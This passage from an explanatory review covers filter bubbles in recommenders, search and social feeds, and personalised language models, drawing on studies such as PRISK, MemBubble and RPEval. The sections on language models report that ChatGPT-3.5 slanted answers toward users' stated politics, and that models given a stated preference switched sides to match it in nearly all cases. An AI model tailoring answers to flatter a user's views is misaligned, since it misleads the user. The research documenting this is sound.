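| Amazon books | 0.0172 | 0.0184 | 0.808 | 0.740 |
| MovieLens films | 0.2569 | 0.2626 | 0.651 | 0.594 |

Precision, here the share of recommendations that match hidden choices, went up slightly in all three cases. Without the blending, the correction was stronger and the own-community share for books fell to 0.624, but precision fell to 0.0168, just below the original system's. The blended correction was fairly weak on Gowalla, where the lists still contained more own-community items than either the histories or the hidden choices. Tang and colleagues left the effect over repeated rounds to future work.

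A community can therefore also be a filter bubble. A system that uses the records of similar users may recommend a documentary to Ana, who tagged only thrillers, but only one that people like her already watch. Adding examples from similar users could make a prompt look more varied while still drawing only on the same community.

This kind of bubble can cover many subjects. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a user's top five films covered nine genres even though the first four came from the user's own community. After the correction, the five films covered eleven genres. Counting genres would therefore not have shown most of what the index measures.

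### Popularity bias

Using examples from all users avoids confining a person to one community, but it favours popular items. A film that thousands of people have rated appears in many similar users' records, while an obscure film may appear in none. Recommender systems therefore tend to recommend popular items more often than people's own histories would justify.

Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019) studied popularity bias among 6,040 MovieLens users in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*. They called a film popular if it was in the top 20% by number of ratings, and called the fifth of users with the smallest share of popular films "niche". More than half of a niche user's films were unpopular, yet most of the algorithms they tested recommended almost entirely popular films. Niche users also had the longest histories on average, so a long history did not prevent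 this mismatch.

Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, also measured the effect on accuracy. He divided the users in each of three datasets into equal-sized groups by how much they favoured popular items. The table compares the least and most mainstream groups under a standard form of collaborative filtering. Popularity lift is how much more popular the recommendations are than the items in the user's history, so 0.64 means 64% more popular.

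| Data (rating scale) | Error, least mainstream | Error, most mainstream | Lift, least mainstream | Lift, most mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films (1–5) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| MyAnimeList anime (1–10) | 1.37 | 1.31 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Last.fm music (1–1,000) | 54.32 | 49.75 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

Errors for the least mainstream users were 5% to 11% larger. This gap is modest, and some of it may arise because rarely rated items are harder to predict for anyone. The difference in popularity lift is much larger for films and anime, but it is reversed for music. Kowald attributes the reversal to the measure counting each artist once, however many times a person plays them.

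Commercial services may do better than these textbook algorithms. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) tested Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music with simulated users and found no evidence that any group was likely to get music more popular than its own. The most concerning result was on YouTube Music, where recommendations for users with unusual tastes had an average popularity of 58.0, compared with 52.8 for the music they supplied, but this difference was not statistically significant.

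Averages can also hide a mismatch. Suppose someone listens to half chart hits and half obscure bands, and a service recommends only moderately popular music. The average popularity could match the listener's history exactly, although none of the recommendations suit them. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole spread of popularity in a person's history with the spread in their recommendations. Adjusting the recommender separately for each user improved the match while preserving the quality of the recommendations.

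Another option is to give some users' data more weight in training. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) did this for very active users with unusual tastes, which reduced popularity bias and in some cases improved overall performance. A pool that gives enough weight to people with unusual tastes therefore need not serve them badly. Whether this also works for minority users of personalised language models needs separate tests.

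### Calibrated recommendation

A recommender optimised only for accuracy can leave out a person's smaller interests, just as the classifier labels all of a sci-fi fan's films "sci-fi". Steck's viewer watches 70% romance and 30% action. If the system has only these genre shares, always predicting romance is right 70% of the time, while predicting the two genres in proportion is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Adding data on which films are popular does not necessarily help. Using figures from MovieLens, Steck estimated that this viewer would be more likely to watch the tenth most popular romance than the most popular action film, so the most accurate list of ten would be all romance.

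Steck's solution, calibrated recommendation, is to match the mix of genres in the list to the mix in the person's history. Let p(g) be genre g's share of the history and q(g) its share of the list. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

C(p, q) = Σ_g p(g) × log( p(g) / q̃(g) )

Here q̃(g) = 0.99 q(g) + 0.01 p(g), which avoids division by zero when the list leaves out a genre. For the 70/30 viewer, a list of seven romance films and three action films scores 0. A list of eight and two scores 0.028, and a list of ten romance films scores 1.13, so the measure penalises the complete loss of a smaller interest very heavily.

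The system then looks for the list I that maximises

(1 − λ) × s(I) − λ × C(p, q(I))

where s(I) is the sum of the recommender's ordinary scores for the films and λ sets how much calibration matters. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the system builds the list one film at a time, always adding the film that improves the total most.

Steck tested this on about 10 million MovieLens ratings of four stars or more, which he treated as plays. The table shows the average mismatch and recall, which measures how many of the hidden plays the list recovers.

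| λ | Recall, 10 films | Mismatch, 10 films | Recall, 50 films | Mismatch, 50 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

In short lists, moderate calibration removed more than half of the mismatch and reduced recall only slightly. Near-complete calibration cut recall by more than half in short lists, but by only about 10% in long ones, which have more room for smaller interests.

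How much a list loses by being calibrated depends partly on what counts as a good list. Recall counts every match, as if the viewer would watch all of them. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) instead assumes that the viewer will watch only one film, is in the mood for romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3, and picks the best film on the list in that genre. A second romance then helps only if it is better than the first. If the films' values follow an exponential distribution, the kth romance adds 0.7/k to the list's expected value and the kth action film adds 0.3/k, in units of an average film's value. The best list of ten therefore has seven romances and three action films, which matches Steck's proportions without a separate term for calibration.

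However, calibration aims to match the user's history, so it preserves any skew in that history. If someone would choose sci-fi half the time but sci-fi makes up 80% of their history, calibration aims for 80%. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) note in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of the method, that it can even reduce variety for a person whose history has only one theme.

Steck recognised that calibrated lists could keep people in their bubbles. He suggested replacing the target with

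p̄(g) = β × p₀(g) + (1 − β) × p(g)

where p₀ can be the average mix across all users. This is the same kind of mixture as the shrinkage estimate for film tags, except that β does not automatically get smaller as a person's history grows. It is also an early version of the proposal to correct one person's history with other people's data. Steck recommended it for practical use but left it out of his experiments, so his results do not tell us whether it works.

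Most of the later research is also offline. Of the 53 papers that Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed, 88% evaluated calibration only on existing data, and just one reported a field test. *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023) describes that test, which calibrated the popularity of recommendations in a live service. Less popular items got more exposure, and the share of recommendations that people clicked on did not fall. The loss of accuracy in offline studies may therefore arise partly because they score lists against what people chose before. None of the reviewed papers reported a comparable field test of calibration by genre.

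## Field studies of search, feeds and recommendations

Field studies test all three filter-bubble claims on real people: narrower output, less variety overall and changed views. Some researchers record what people see and choose on a live service. Others run experiments, randomly assigning people to different versions of a service and then comparing the groups.

### What search engines show different people

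In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) measured how often search results depend on who is searching, as in Pariser's story about two people searching for "BP". They recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, whose browsers ran the same 80 searches. Two new accounts with almost no history ran each search at the same moment. Results can differ for reasons other than personalisation, such as an update to the search engine's index, so the researchers used the differences between the two new accounts as a baseline. Above that baseline, 11.7% of the real users' results differed on Google and 15.8% on Bing. The top results differed less often than those further down.

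To find what caused Google to personalise results, Hannák and colleagues created accounts that differed in one respect at a time, such as age, gender, or the searches, clicks or browsing in their history. Each account ran 120 searches a day for 30 days. Only being logged in and the computer's internet address, which indicates its location, changed the results measurably. History had no measurable effect. Most of the personalisation that real users saw also concerned location, such as which branch of a shop came up. However, the invented accounts had much less history than a real person's. The data also come from 2012 and 2013, and Google may use history more today.

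Very recent searches affected Google's results. If someone searched for "hawaii" and then immediately for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the results included its shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes.

In *You can't see what you can't see* (2019), Salehi and colleagues found a much larger difference in academic searches. Only 53% of results appeared both with and without personalisation. But they removed personalisation by searching through Startpage and Tor, which also hide the searcher's location, so location may explain part of the gap.

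Search results can differ between users without being narrower. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) measured the political leaning of the news people saw on Google around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. A browser extension saved the result pages of 276 volunteers in 2018 and 459 in 2020. Each news site had a score from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did). The table shows the gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

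| News measured | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| In the Google results people saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| In the Google results people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| On all the sites people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in search results is similar to the distance between *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, while the gap in all visits is similar to the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. Google therefore showed strong partisans fairly similar news, and their own choices were more partisan. Differences in age, other personal characteristics and the wording of searches largely explained the small gap in results. The scores are averages, though, so someone who saw a mix of left-wing and right-wing sites could have the same score as someone who saw only centrist ones.

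Search may also bring people with different politics to the same site. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) compares visitors who reached news sites through Google with those who arrived in other ways. The visitors placed themselves on a political scale from 0 to 10. The variance of their positions averaged 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits, so the Google audiences were more mixed. This variance measures how much a site's visitors differ from one another politically, which can increase even if each person visits fewer sites.

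### Variety in films and podcasts

On MovieLens, recommendations became slightly narrower as people used the site. Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Exploring the filter bubble*, using tags to measure how similar films were. They dropped each person's first 15 ratings and those from the following three months, partly to exclude films that people had seen before joining, and divided the rest into blocks of ten. One group of users had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and the other had never taken any.

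The films people rated also became more alike over time, but less so for those who took recommendations. In a summary of the research, Nguyen (2014) concludes that people's choices narrow naturally as their preferences develop and that a recommender can slow this down. But users decided for themselves whether to follow the recommendations, so those who did may already have been more open to unfamiliar films.

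*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home page offered each of them ten podcasts. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. Each person in the other group was offered the podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

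Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.90%. To measure variety, Holtz and colleagues sorted streams into 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, and calculated each listener's entropy:

−Σ s(c) × ln s(c)

Here s(c) is the share of the person's streams in category c. Entropy is zero if all the streams are in one category and increases as they spread out. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, entropy was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. For someone with two categories, that is roughly the change from a 69/31 split to a 76/24 split.

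The 11.51% figure does not isolate the effect on individuals, because personalisation also led more people to try podcasts, and newcomers may have tried only one. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast in either group. Among these people, entropy still fell by 0.070. This estimate assumes that age, gender and account age are enough to identify such people statistically.

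The differences between listeners' category mixes also grew, by 5.96% on one measure. But average entropy rose by 21.16% across everyone in the experiment, including those who streamed nothing and had an entropy of zero. Even a single podcast adds variety for someone who had used Spotify only for music.

This experiment is relevant to the proposal to add community examples because the comparison group's recommendations came from the choices of similar people. Those recommendations led to fewer podcast streams overall, but to more varied listening among people who streamed podcasts. The comparison does not show what would happen if a system combined similar people's choices with the user's own history.

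Other field experiments have produced mixed results. Holtz and colleagues cite Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019), who found that personalised online news narrowed what individuals read, including in unpersonalised parts of the website. They also cite Lee and Hosanagar (2019), who found that introducing a recommender maintained or increased individual variety but made sales across all customers less diverse.

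### Political content in people's feeds

Facebook users typically see far more from sources that share their politics than from opposing sources. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, analysed data on all active adult users in the United States. They used Facebook's own software to estimate the politics of users and of the friends, pages and groups in their feeds. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. For 20.6% of users, more than three-quarters came from like-minded sources.

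Most of this material was not political. Posts about politics made up 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%. Feeds draw mainly on friends, pages and groups that users have chosen, so the algorithm cannot be the only reason users see so much from like-minded sources.

On X, formerly Twitter, people can choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which lists posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts participants would see in each feed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic feed, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

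The algorithmic feed also showed a larger conservative share of political posts than the chronological feed, rising from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. If the algorithm had only given people more of what they already agreed with, the share would have fallen for Democrats. The results for activists were closer to a filter bubble, because the algorithm gave the largest boost to activists on each person's own side.

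### Whether opinions changed

Nyhan and colleagues also tested whether showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources would change their politics. For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook moved these posts further down the feed for a randomly chosen half of 23,377 users. Like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what that group saw, compared with 53.7% for the other group. The share from the opposite side was only modestly higher, at 27.9% compared with 20.7%, because many of the replacement posts came from sources without a clear leaning.

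The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight political outcomes, including hostility towards the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the slanted version, and two did in the balanced version. The lists came from YouTube's real recommendations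 but did not depend on anyone's viewing history, so the experiments tested exposure to slanted lists, not personalisation itself.

On average, the slant increased the proportion of liberal videos among those that liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and reduced it among those that conservatives chose by 12 points. It had little effect on policy attitudes, and most changes were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slanted version made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and made moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos, and it made no detectable difference whether the videos became more extreme or stayed about the same.

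The X experiment did find a political effect. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for an average of seven weeks in summer 2023. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
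|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.124 | +0.017 |
| Partisanship and hostility towards the other party | −0.004 | +0.002 |

Only the first two effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. People whose algorithm was switched on became 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change.

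This is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, but weaker evidence for a filter bubble. The algorithm promoted conservative posts to everyone, so the change may have come from its political leaning rather than from personalisation that narrowed each user's feed.

### How variety can fall while opinions stay the same

A large percentage change in a feed may only slightly change the political information a person gets. In the Facebook experiment, the average person saw 143 posts a day from like-minded sources with the normal feed and 92 with the altered one. If about 7% of those posts were political, the difference was three or four political posts a day. People also got information from television, friends and other websites, which the experiment did not alter.

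The difference was also small in the YouTube experiments. People chose at most four videos, so a change of 12 percentage points was about half a video per person, and 6 points was about a quarter. The first video, which the researchers picked, had a clearer effect. Moderates who got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative if their first video was conservative than if it was liberal.

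People's own choices also limit the effect of a change in recommendations. Facebook users who were shown fewer like-minded posts became more likely to react to or comment on the ones they still saw. In the YouTube experiments, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had picked at random, even when the recommendations were balanced.

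Narrowing may also remove little that would have changed someone's mind. A person who already supports stricter gun control may learn little from another video in favour of it. Much of the variety that recommenders affect has nothing to do with opinions. A Spotify listener who replaces true crime with more comedy has a narrower mix of podcasts, but there is no obvious reason for their politics to change.

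### Whether short experiments miss slow effects

Someone who believes in filter bubbles could object that experiments lasting minutes or months are too short to show changes in opinion that take years. The strength of this objection depends on what each experiment could detect.

| Experiment | Length of exposure | Did recommendations respond to people's choices? | Precision of the results on opinions |
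|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-style site | 23 minutes on average | Only to the last video | Could reliably detect 0.02 to 0.04 on a 0–1 scale |
| X | 7 weeks on average | Yes, in the algorithmic feed | Switching on: 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) |
| Facebook | 3 months | Yes | Ruled out 0.12 standard deviations or more |

Twenty-three minutes is long for a persuasion experiment. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many of those experiments produced strong effects. The effect of the starting video also suggests that the attitude questions were sensitive enough to pick up immediate persuasion. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an effect too small to detect after one session might still matter after hundreds.

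The Facebook experiment sets a tighter limit on how large slow effects could be. For seven of the eight outcomes, the estimated effect was 0.03 standard deviations or less, and the researchers could exclude effects larger than about 0.1. If the same effect were added every three months, 0.03 would become 0.12 after a year, and 0.1 would become 0.4, which is substantial. However, the effects of political messages often fade, so they may not accumulate this way.

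The experiment also reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, partly for ethical reasons. Nyhan and colleagues note that increasing it might polarise people even if reducing it does not make them more moderate. They also could not measure the effects of the years people had already spent on Facebook.

On X, switching the algorithm on changed people's opinions, but switching it off did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. After it was switched on, 11.7% of people followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Even in a purely chronological feed, the first group would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

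This could explain why Guess and colleagues (2023) found no political effects when they gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, since those users would still have seen posts from the accounts they had come to follow. It explains Nyhan and colleagues' result less convincingly, because their experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources that people already followed. The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off might also arise because users on the chronological feed had chosen it, and Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out that these users differed in ways the survey did not measure.

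The X experiment found a political effect within seven weeks, which also weakens the claim that short experiments are bound to miss such effects. Party loyalty may change more slowly than opinions about current events, as the University of St.Gallen suggests in its summary of the experiment, so slow effects on political identity are still plausible. But experiments lasting weeks or months would have a reasonable chance of detecting any large effects of filter bubbles on views about current issues.

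Averages could still hide effects on a small group. In Robertson and colleagues' sample, about 12% of people made 90% of visits to unreliable news sites. Nyhan and colleagues looked for stronger effects among subgroups, including people who already saw the most like-minded content, and none of their 272 estimates was statistically significant. A very small group with an unusual response would be hard to detect even in samples of this size.

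### Where real users differ from simulated ones

In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a user's interests keep growing stronger as the system recommends the same items. On MovieLens, recommendations narrowed only slightly, and the choices of people who took them narrowed less than the choices of those who did not. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar can reproduce the MovieLens pattern with a different simulation, in which people choose increasingly similar items even without recommendations. Adding a recommender to this simulation makes each person's choices more varied but makes different people's choices more alike. Whether a recommender narrows people's choices in a simulation can therefore depend on how the simulation models choice.

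The Spotify experiment could not test the runaway loop, because Spotify had fixed each person's ten recommendations before it began, and new choices could not change them. So although the effects on listening shrank quickly after the two weeks ended, this is not evidence against the loop. Spotify also gave everyone the personalised version in late May, which would have reduced any remaining difference between the groups.

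Users became more alike in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, but in Holtz and colleagues' Spotify study, listeners given personalised recommendations became less alike. The studies used different comparisons, which may explain the difference. Chaney and colleagues compared their systems with an ideal recommender, while Holtz and colleagues compared personalised recommendations with lists of popular podcasts, which already push people towards the same shows.

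The choice of comparison may also explain why Holtz and colleagues' results differed from Lee and Hosanagar's. Holtz and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that they measured categories while Lee and Hosanagar measured sales of individual products. That difference alone cannot explain the disagreement, because personalisation also spread listening over more shows when Holtz and colleagues looked at individual podcasts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every show gets the same number of streams and approaches 1 if one show gets them all, fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

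The best field evidence of a lasting feedback effect comes from X, where the algorithm influenced whom people followed and those accounts then influenced what they saw. This is only part of the loop in the simulations, which repeat the process for many rounds. A loop can also weaken if a system gives more weight to recent choices. Liu and colleagues report that Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tested this on YouTube with automated accounts that began with real people's viewing histories. When accounts with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon became more moderate.

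## Controlled tests of language models given a profile or memory

The field studies examined systems that choose from existing pages, posts or films. An assistant writes its own answers, so information about a user can affect which options it mentions. Researchers can test this by asking a model the same question with and without that information. Nothing else changes, so any consistent difference between the answers must come from the information. Like LaMP scores, the results show only what a system offers.

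*Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (Lazovich, 2023) describes an early test that gave ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation before asking it factual questions about public figures and organisations. Left-leaning users tended to get more positive statements about left-leaning politicians and news outlets, and right-leaning users about right-leaning ones. Some answers also included or left out particular facts depending on the user's politics. The test examined slant but did not count the options each answer offered.

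### Fewer useful options with a profile

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, did count options. Their test, PRISK, covers 13 models under four conditions: no personal context, a user profile, retrieved memories, or both. Each profile lists ten attributes, including age, job, education, finances, health, mood and a stated preference. Some profiles come from Reddit posts, and a model generated the rest. The memories are invented conversations on subjects close to the question but contain nothing that helps answer it.

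To measure narrowing, Wang and colleagues combined 50 users with 100 open-ended requests for advice, such as a question about common kinds of side income. They collected the options that appeared in any user's answers and merged the duplicates, which left about 20 options per question. A model then labelled which of these would be useful to each user. Useful-item recall is the share of those options that an answer mentions:

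recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

Here C is the set of options in the answer and A is the set that would be useful to this user. If 16 options would be useful and the answer mentions six of them, recall is 37.5%. The table gives recall in percent for five of the models and the average for all 13.

| Model | No context | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4 | 34.2 | 66.4 | 35.1 |
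| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.5 | 46.9 | 85.1 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.6 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 50.7 |
| Average of 13 models | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |

Recall fell in all 13 models, and the profile reduced it more than the memories did in each one. This comparison may understate the effect of memories, because the system first decided whether to retrieve any, and some answers may have had none. Recall was on average 41.7 percentage points lower with both the profile and memories than with no context, which Wang and colleagues report as a 41.7% loss. In relative terms, the models lost about half of the useful options.

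The options left out varied with the users' attributes. On the question about side income, users aged 22 or under got more suggestions of online surveys and small digital tasks, and fewer of professional work. Women got more suggestions of selling crafts. People in poor health got fewer suggestions of consulting, although the labelling instructions counted it as reasonable for someone who is ill. Wang and colleagues tested 42 options against many attributes, so some of these differences would look significant by chance.

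PRISK also tested for slant, as Lazovich had. For example, a user whose profile included a dislike of German idealism asked for an assessment of the philosopher Hegel. A model judge scored how balanced each answer was, and the average score fell from 86.9 without context to 30.9 with a profile. When the researchers reversed the stated preference, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side.

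### How large the fall in PRISK is

A second calculation in the same paper gives a much smaller effect on recall. Wang and colleagues fitted a regression to 800 scores, four for each of 200 pairs of a user and a question:

score = β₀ + β₁ × profile + β₂ × memory + β₃ × profile × memory + pair effect + error

"Profile" is 1 if the prompt contains a profile and 0 if not, and "memory" is coded the same way for memories. β₁ is therefore the effect of adding a profile when there are no memories. Based on the averages in the table, it should be about 0.435 − 0.813 = −0.378, but the regression gives −0.055, a loss of 5.5 percentage points instead of 37.8. For memories, the effect should be −0.263 based on the table, but the regression gives −0.025.

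Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap. A difference of scale probably isn't the reason, because it would shrink both effects by the same factor, but one is about seven times too small and the other about eleven. The method also seems sound, because for unneeded personal references, which the judge scored from 1 to 5, the regression gives a profile effect of −2.05, close to the −1.96 that the table implies.

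The regression most likely used recall figures other than those in the table. Recall also differs elsewhere in the paper. In a separate check on the number of retrieved memories, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 62.5% with a profile and three memories, compared with 30.6% in the main results under what should be the same conditions. The counting method might explain this difference. The researchers sampled 20 answers per case, and pooling the options from all 20 would give a higher recall than counting those in a single answer, but they do not specify which figures use which method.

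In both calculations, profiles narrow the answers, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain. The loss could be anywhere from about 5 to nearly 40 percentage points.

### Memories built from real chats

In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested complete memory systems using two public collections of real chatbot conversations. They used models to find preferences people had expressed, such as writing a certain kind of program in Python. For each preference, a model wrote a question in the same category but about a different situation, so that the preferred option was a natural answer but not the only one. They kept only questions that produced varied answers without memory, which left 1,000 cases.

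In one case, a French speaker had asked for help writing about the guitarist Pat Metheny, a "genius composer" who had broadened the user's taste in music. The test question was "Name one musician to represent a country at a cultural diplomatic event." GPT-5.6-Luna answered it ten times without memory and ten times with each of the five memory systems. Without memory, it named Yo-Yo Ma seven times and three other musicians once each. It named Pat Metheny all ten times with four of the memory systems and nine times with the fifth. With one system, four of the ten answers proposed him as a representative of France, although he is American.

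Tan and colleagues used a model to group answers that were equivalent for the user. They then measured variety by entropy, as in the Spotify experiment, but with logarithms to base 2, which gives a result in bits. The seven-one-one-one split has an entropy of 1.36 bits, and ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. (The tests of LoGo use normalised entropy, so their scores are not directly comparable.)

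They repeated this with six models. The full history was the conversation containing the preference, mixed with up to 50 others. The table shows the average change from answers without any history.

| What the model received | What the system stores | Change in entropy | Change in distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Nothing, since the whole history is in the prompt | +2.4% | +1.8% |
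| MemoryOS | Recent exchanges, topical segments and personal details | −21.8% | −16.5% |
| NaiveRAG | Whole past conversations | −22.8% | −17.1% |
| MemoryBank | Conversations, summaries and a portrait of the user | −39.6% | −28.6% |
| A-Mem | Notes with links between them | −39.9% | −28.7% |
| mem0 | Short facts | −46.7% | −33.9% |

Across the five memory systems, the entropy of the models' answers fell by 34.1% on average. All ten answers were equivalent in about 34% of cases with memory, compared with 6% without it and 9.5% with the full history. Newer models were not clearly less affected. Entropy fell by about 43% on average for GPT-6-Sol, the most of the six models, and by about 24% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, partly because Gemini's answers were less varied to begin with.

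The effect of putting the full history in the prompt varied between models, which the average does not show. Entropy fell by about a quarter in Claude Haiku 4.5 and rose by about a fifth in GLM-5.3-flash, so using the full history is not a safe remedy for every model.

### Extracting and selecting memories

The full history and the memory systems both contain the preference, so access to it is not enough to explain the narrowing. Its prominence in the prompt seems to matter more. In the full history, the preference appears in one of about 38 conversations. A memory system searches for material that resembles the question, and it is likely to find that conversation because each question is in the same category as the preference. Retrieval has a similar effect in film tagging, where it can fill a prompt with films that all have the same tag.

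Extraction can make the preference even more prominent by removing its context. The user who praised Pat Metheny mostly wanted help with wording and translation, but a system that stores short facts might record only that the user admires him. A model given this as one of a few facts about the user could easily treat it as important for any question about music.

The results only partly separate the effects of selection and extraction. NaiveRAG retrieves whole conversations without extracting anything, yet it reduced entropy by 22.8%, so selection alone can cause considerable narrowing. The reduction with mem0 was twice as large, which suggests that extraction adds to the effect. But MemoryOS also extracts personal details, and it narrowed answers no more than NaiveRAG did. The systems also retrieved different numbers of items, from three to ten. A cleaner test would vary the extraction method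 while keeping selection fixed.

Answers based on the full history may also stay varied because the models overlook the user's preference. Tan and colleagues found that answers mentioned the preferred option more often under the conditions that reduced variety most. Variety that arises this way is not much of an improvement for someone who wanted a personalised answer.

### Why longer mixed histories reduce the loss

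Tan and colleagues also varied the number of other conversations in the history for 200 of the cases. On the full set of cases, GPT-5.6-Luna gave about 3.6 distinct answers in ten tries without memory. The table shows how many fewer distinct answers the model gave with each memory system.

| Memory system | No other conversations | 20 others | 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank | 1.31 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
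| A-Mem | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| mem0 | 1.24 | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| MemoryOS | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The likely reason is that a larger store dilutes the preference, because more material can compete with it for the few places in the prompt. Retrieving more items can also dilute the preference, though less reliably. With NaiveRAG, the loss fell from 1.27 distinct answers when it retrieved one conversation to 0.88 when it retrieved twenty, but mem0 showed no clear improvement.

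A real person's long history might not have this effect. The tests lengthened each history with random chats in the same language, in practice by other people, and built each case around one preference. A jazz fan's next hundred conversations could mention Pat Metheny many more times, so a longer history would make the preference more prominent. The histories were also fixed, so the tests do not show whether narrow answers lead to narrower questions and then to narrower memories.

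Adding other people's conversations reduced the narrowing here by making the user's preference less prominent, without providing better evidence about the user's taste. This gives little support for using community examples, because the conversations were not chosen to show what anyone would want as an answer to the question.

### Preferences used where they do not apply

Narrowing answers to fit a preference is clearly a mistake if the preference has no bearing on the request. For example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for audio to help them sleep. Their usual taste is a poor guide here, but a search may retrieve it because the stored preference and the request are both about music.

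*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) presents RPEval, a benchmark for this problem. Each case pairs a question with a preference and is labelled "ignore" if the answer should not use the preference, "support" if it should combine the preference with general suggestions, or "dominate" if it should centre on the preference. A model makes a filter-bubble error when it centres its answer on the preference in a case labelled "ignore" or "support".

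Four models were told to judge whether the preference applied and to choose among the three labels. When the correct label was "ignore", human annotators were right 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%. When they wrote full answers, the models rarely made the opposite error of leaving out a relevant preference. With several preferences at once, humans labelled every one correctly in 73% of cases, while no model exceeded 6%.

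Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The multiple-choice results do not support this well, since the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. The results for full written answers support it better, because Qwen2.5-7B correctly ignored the preference in 46% of them and the larger models in 2% to 7%.

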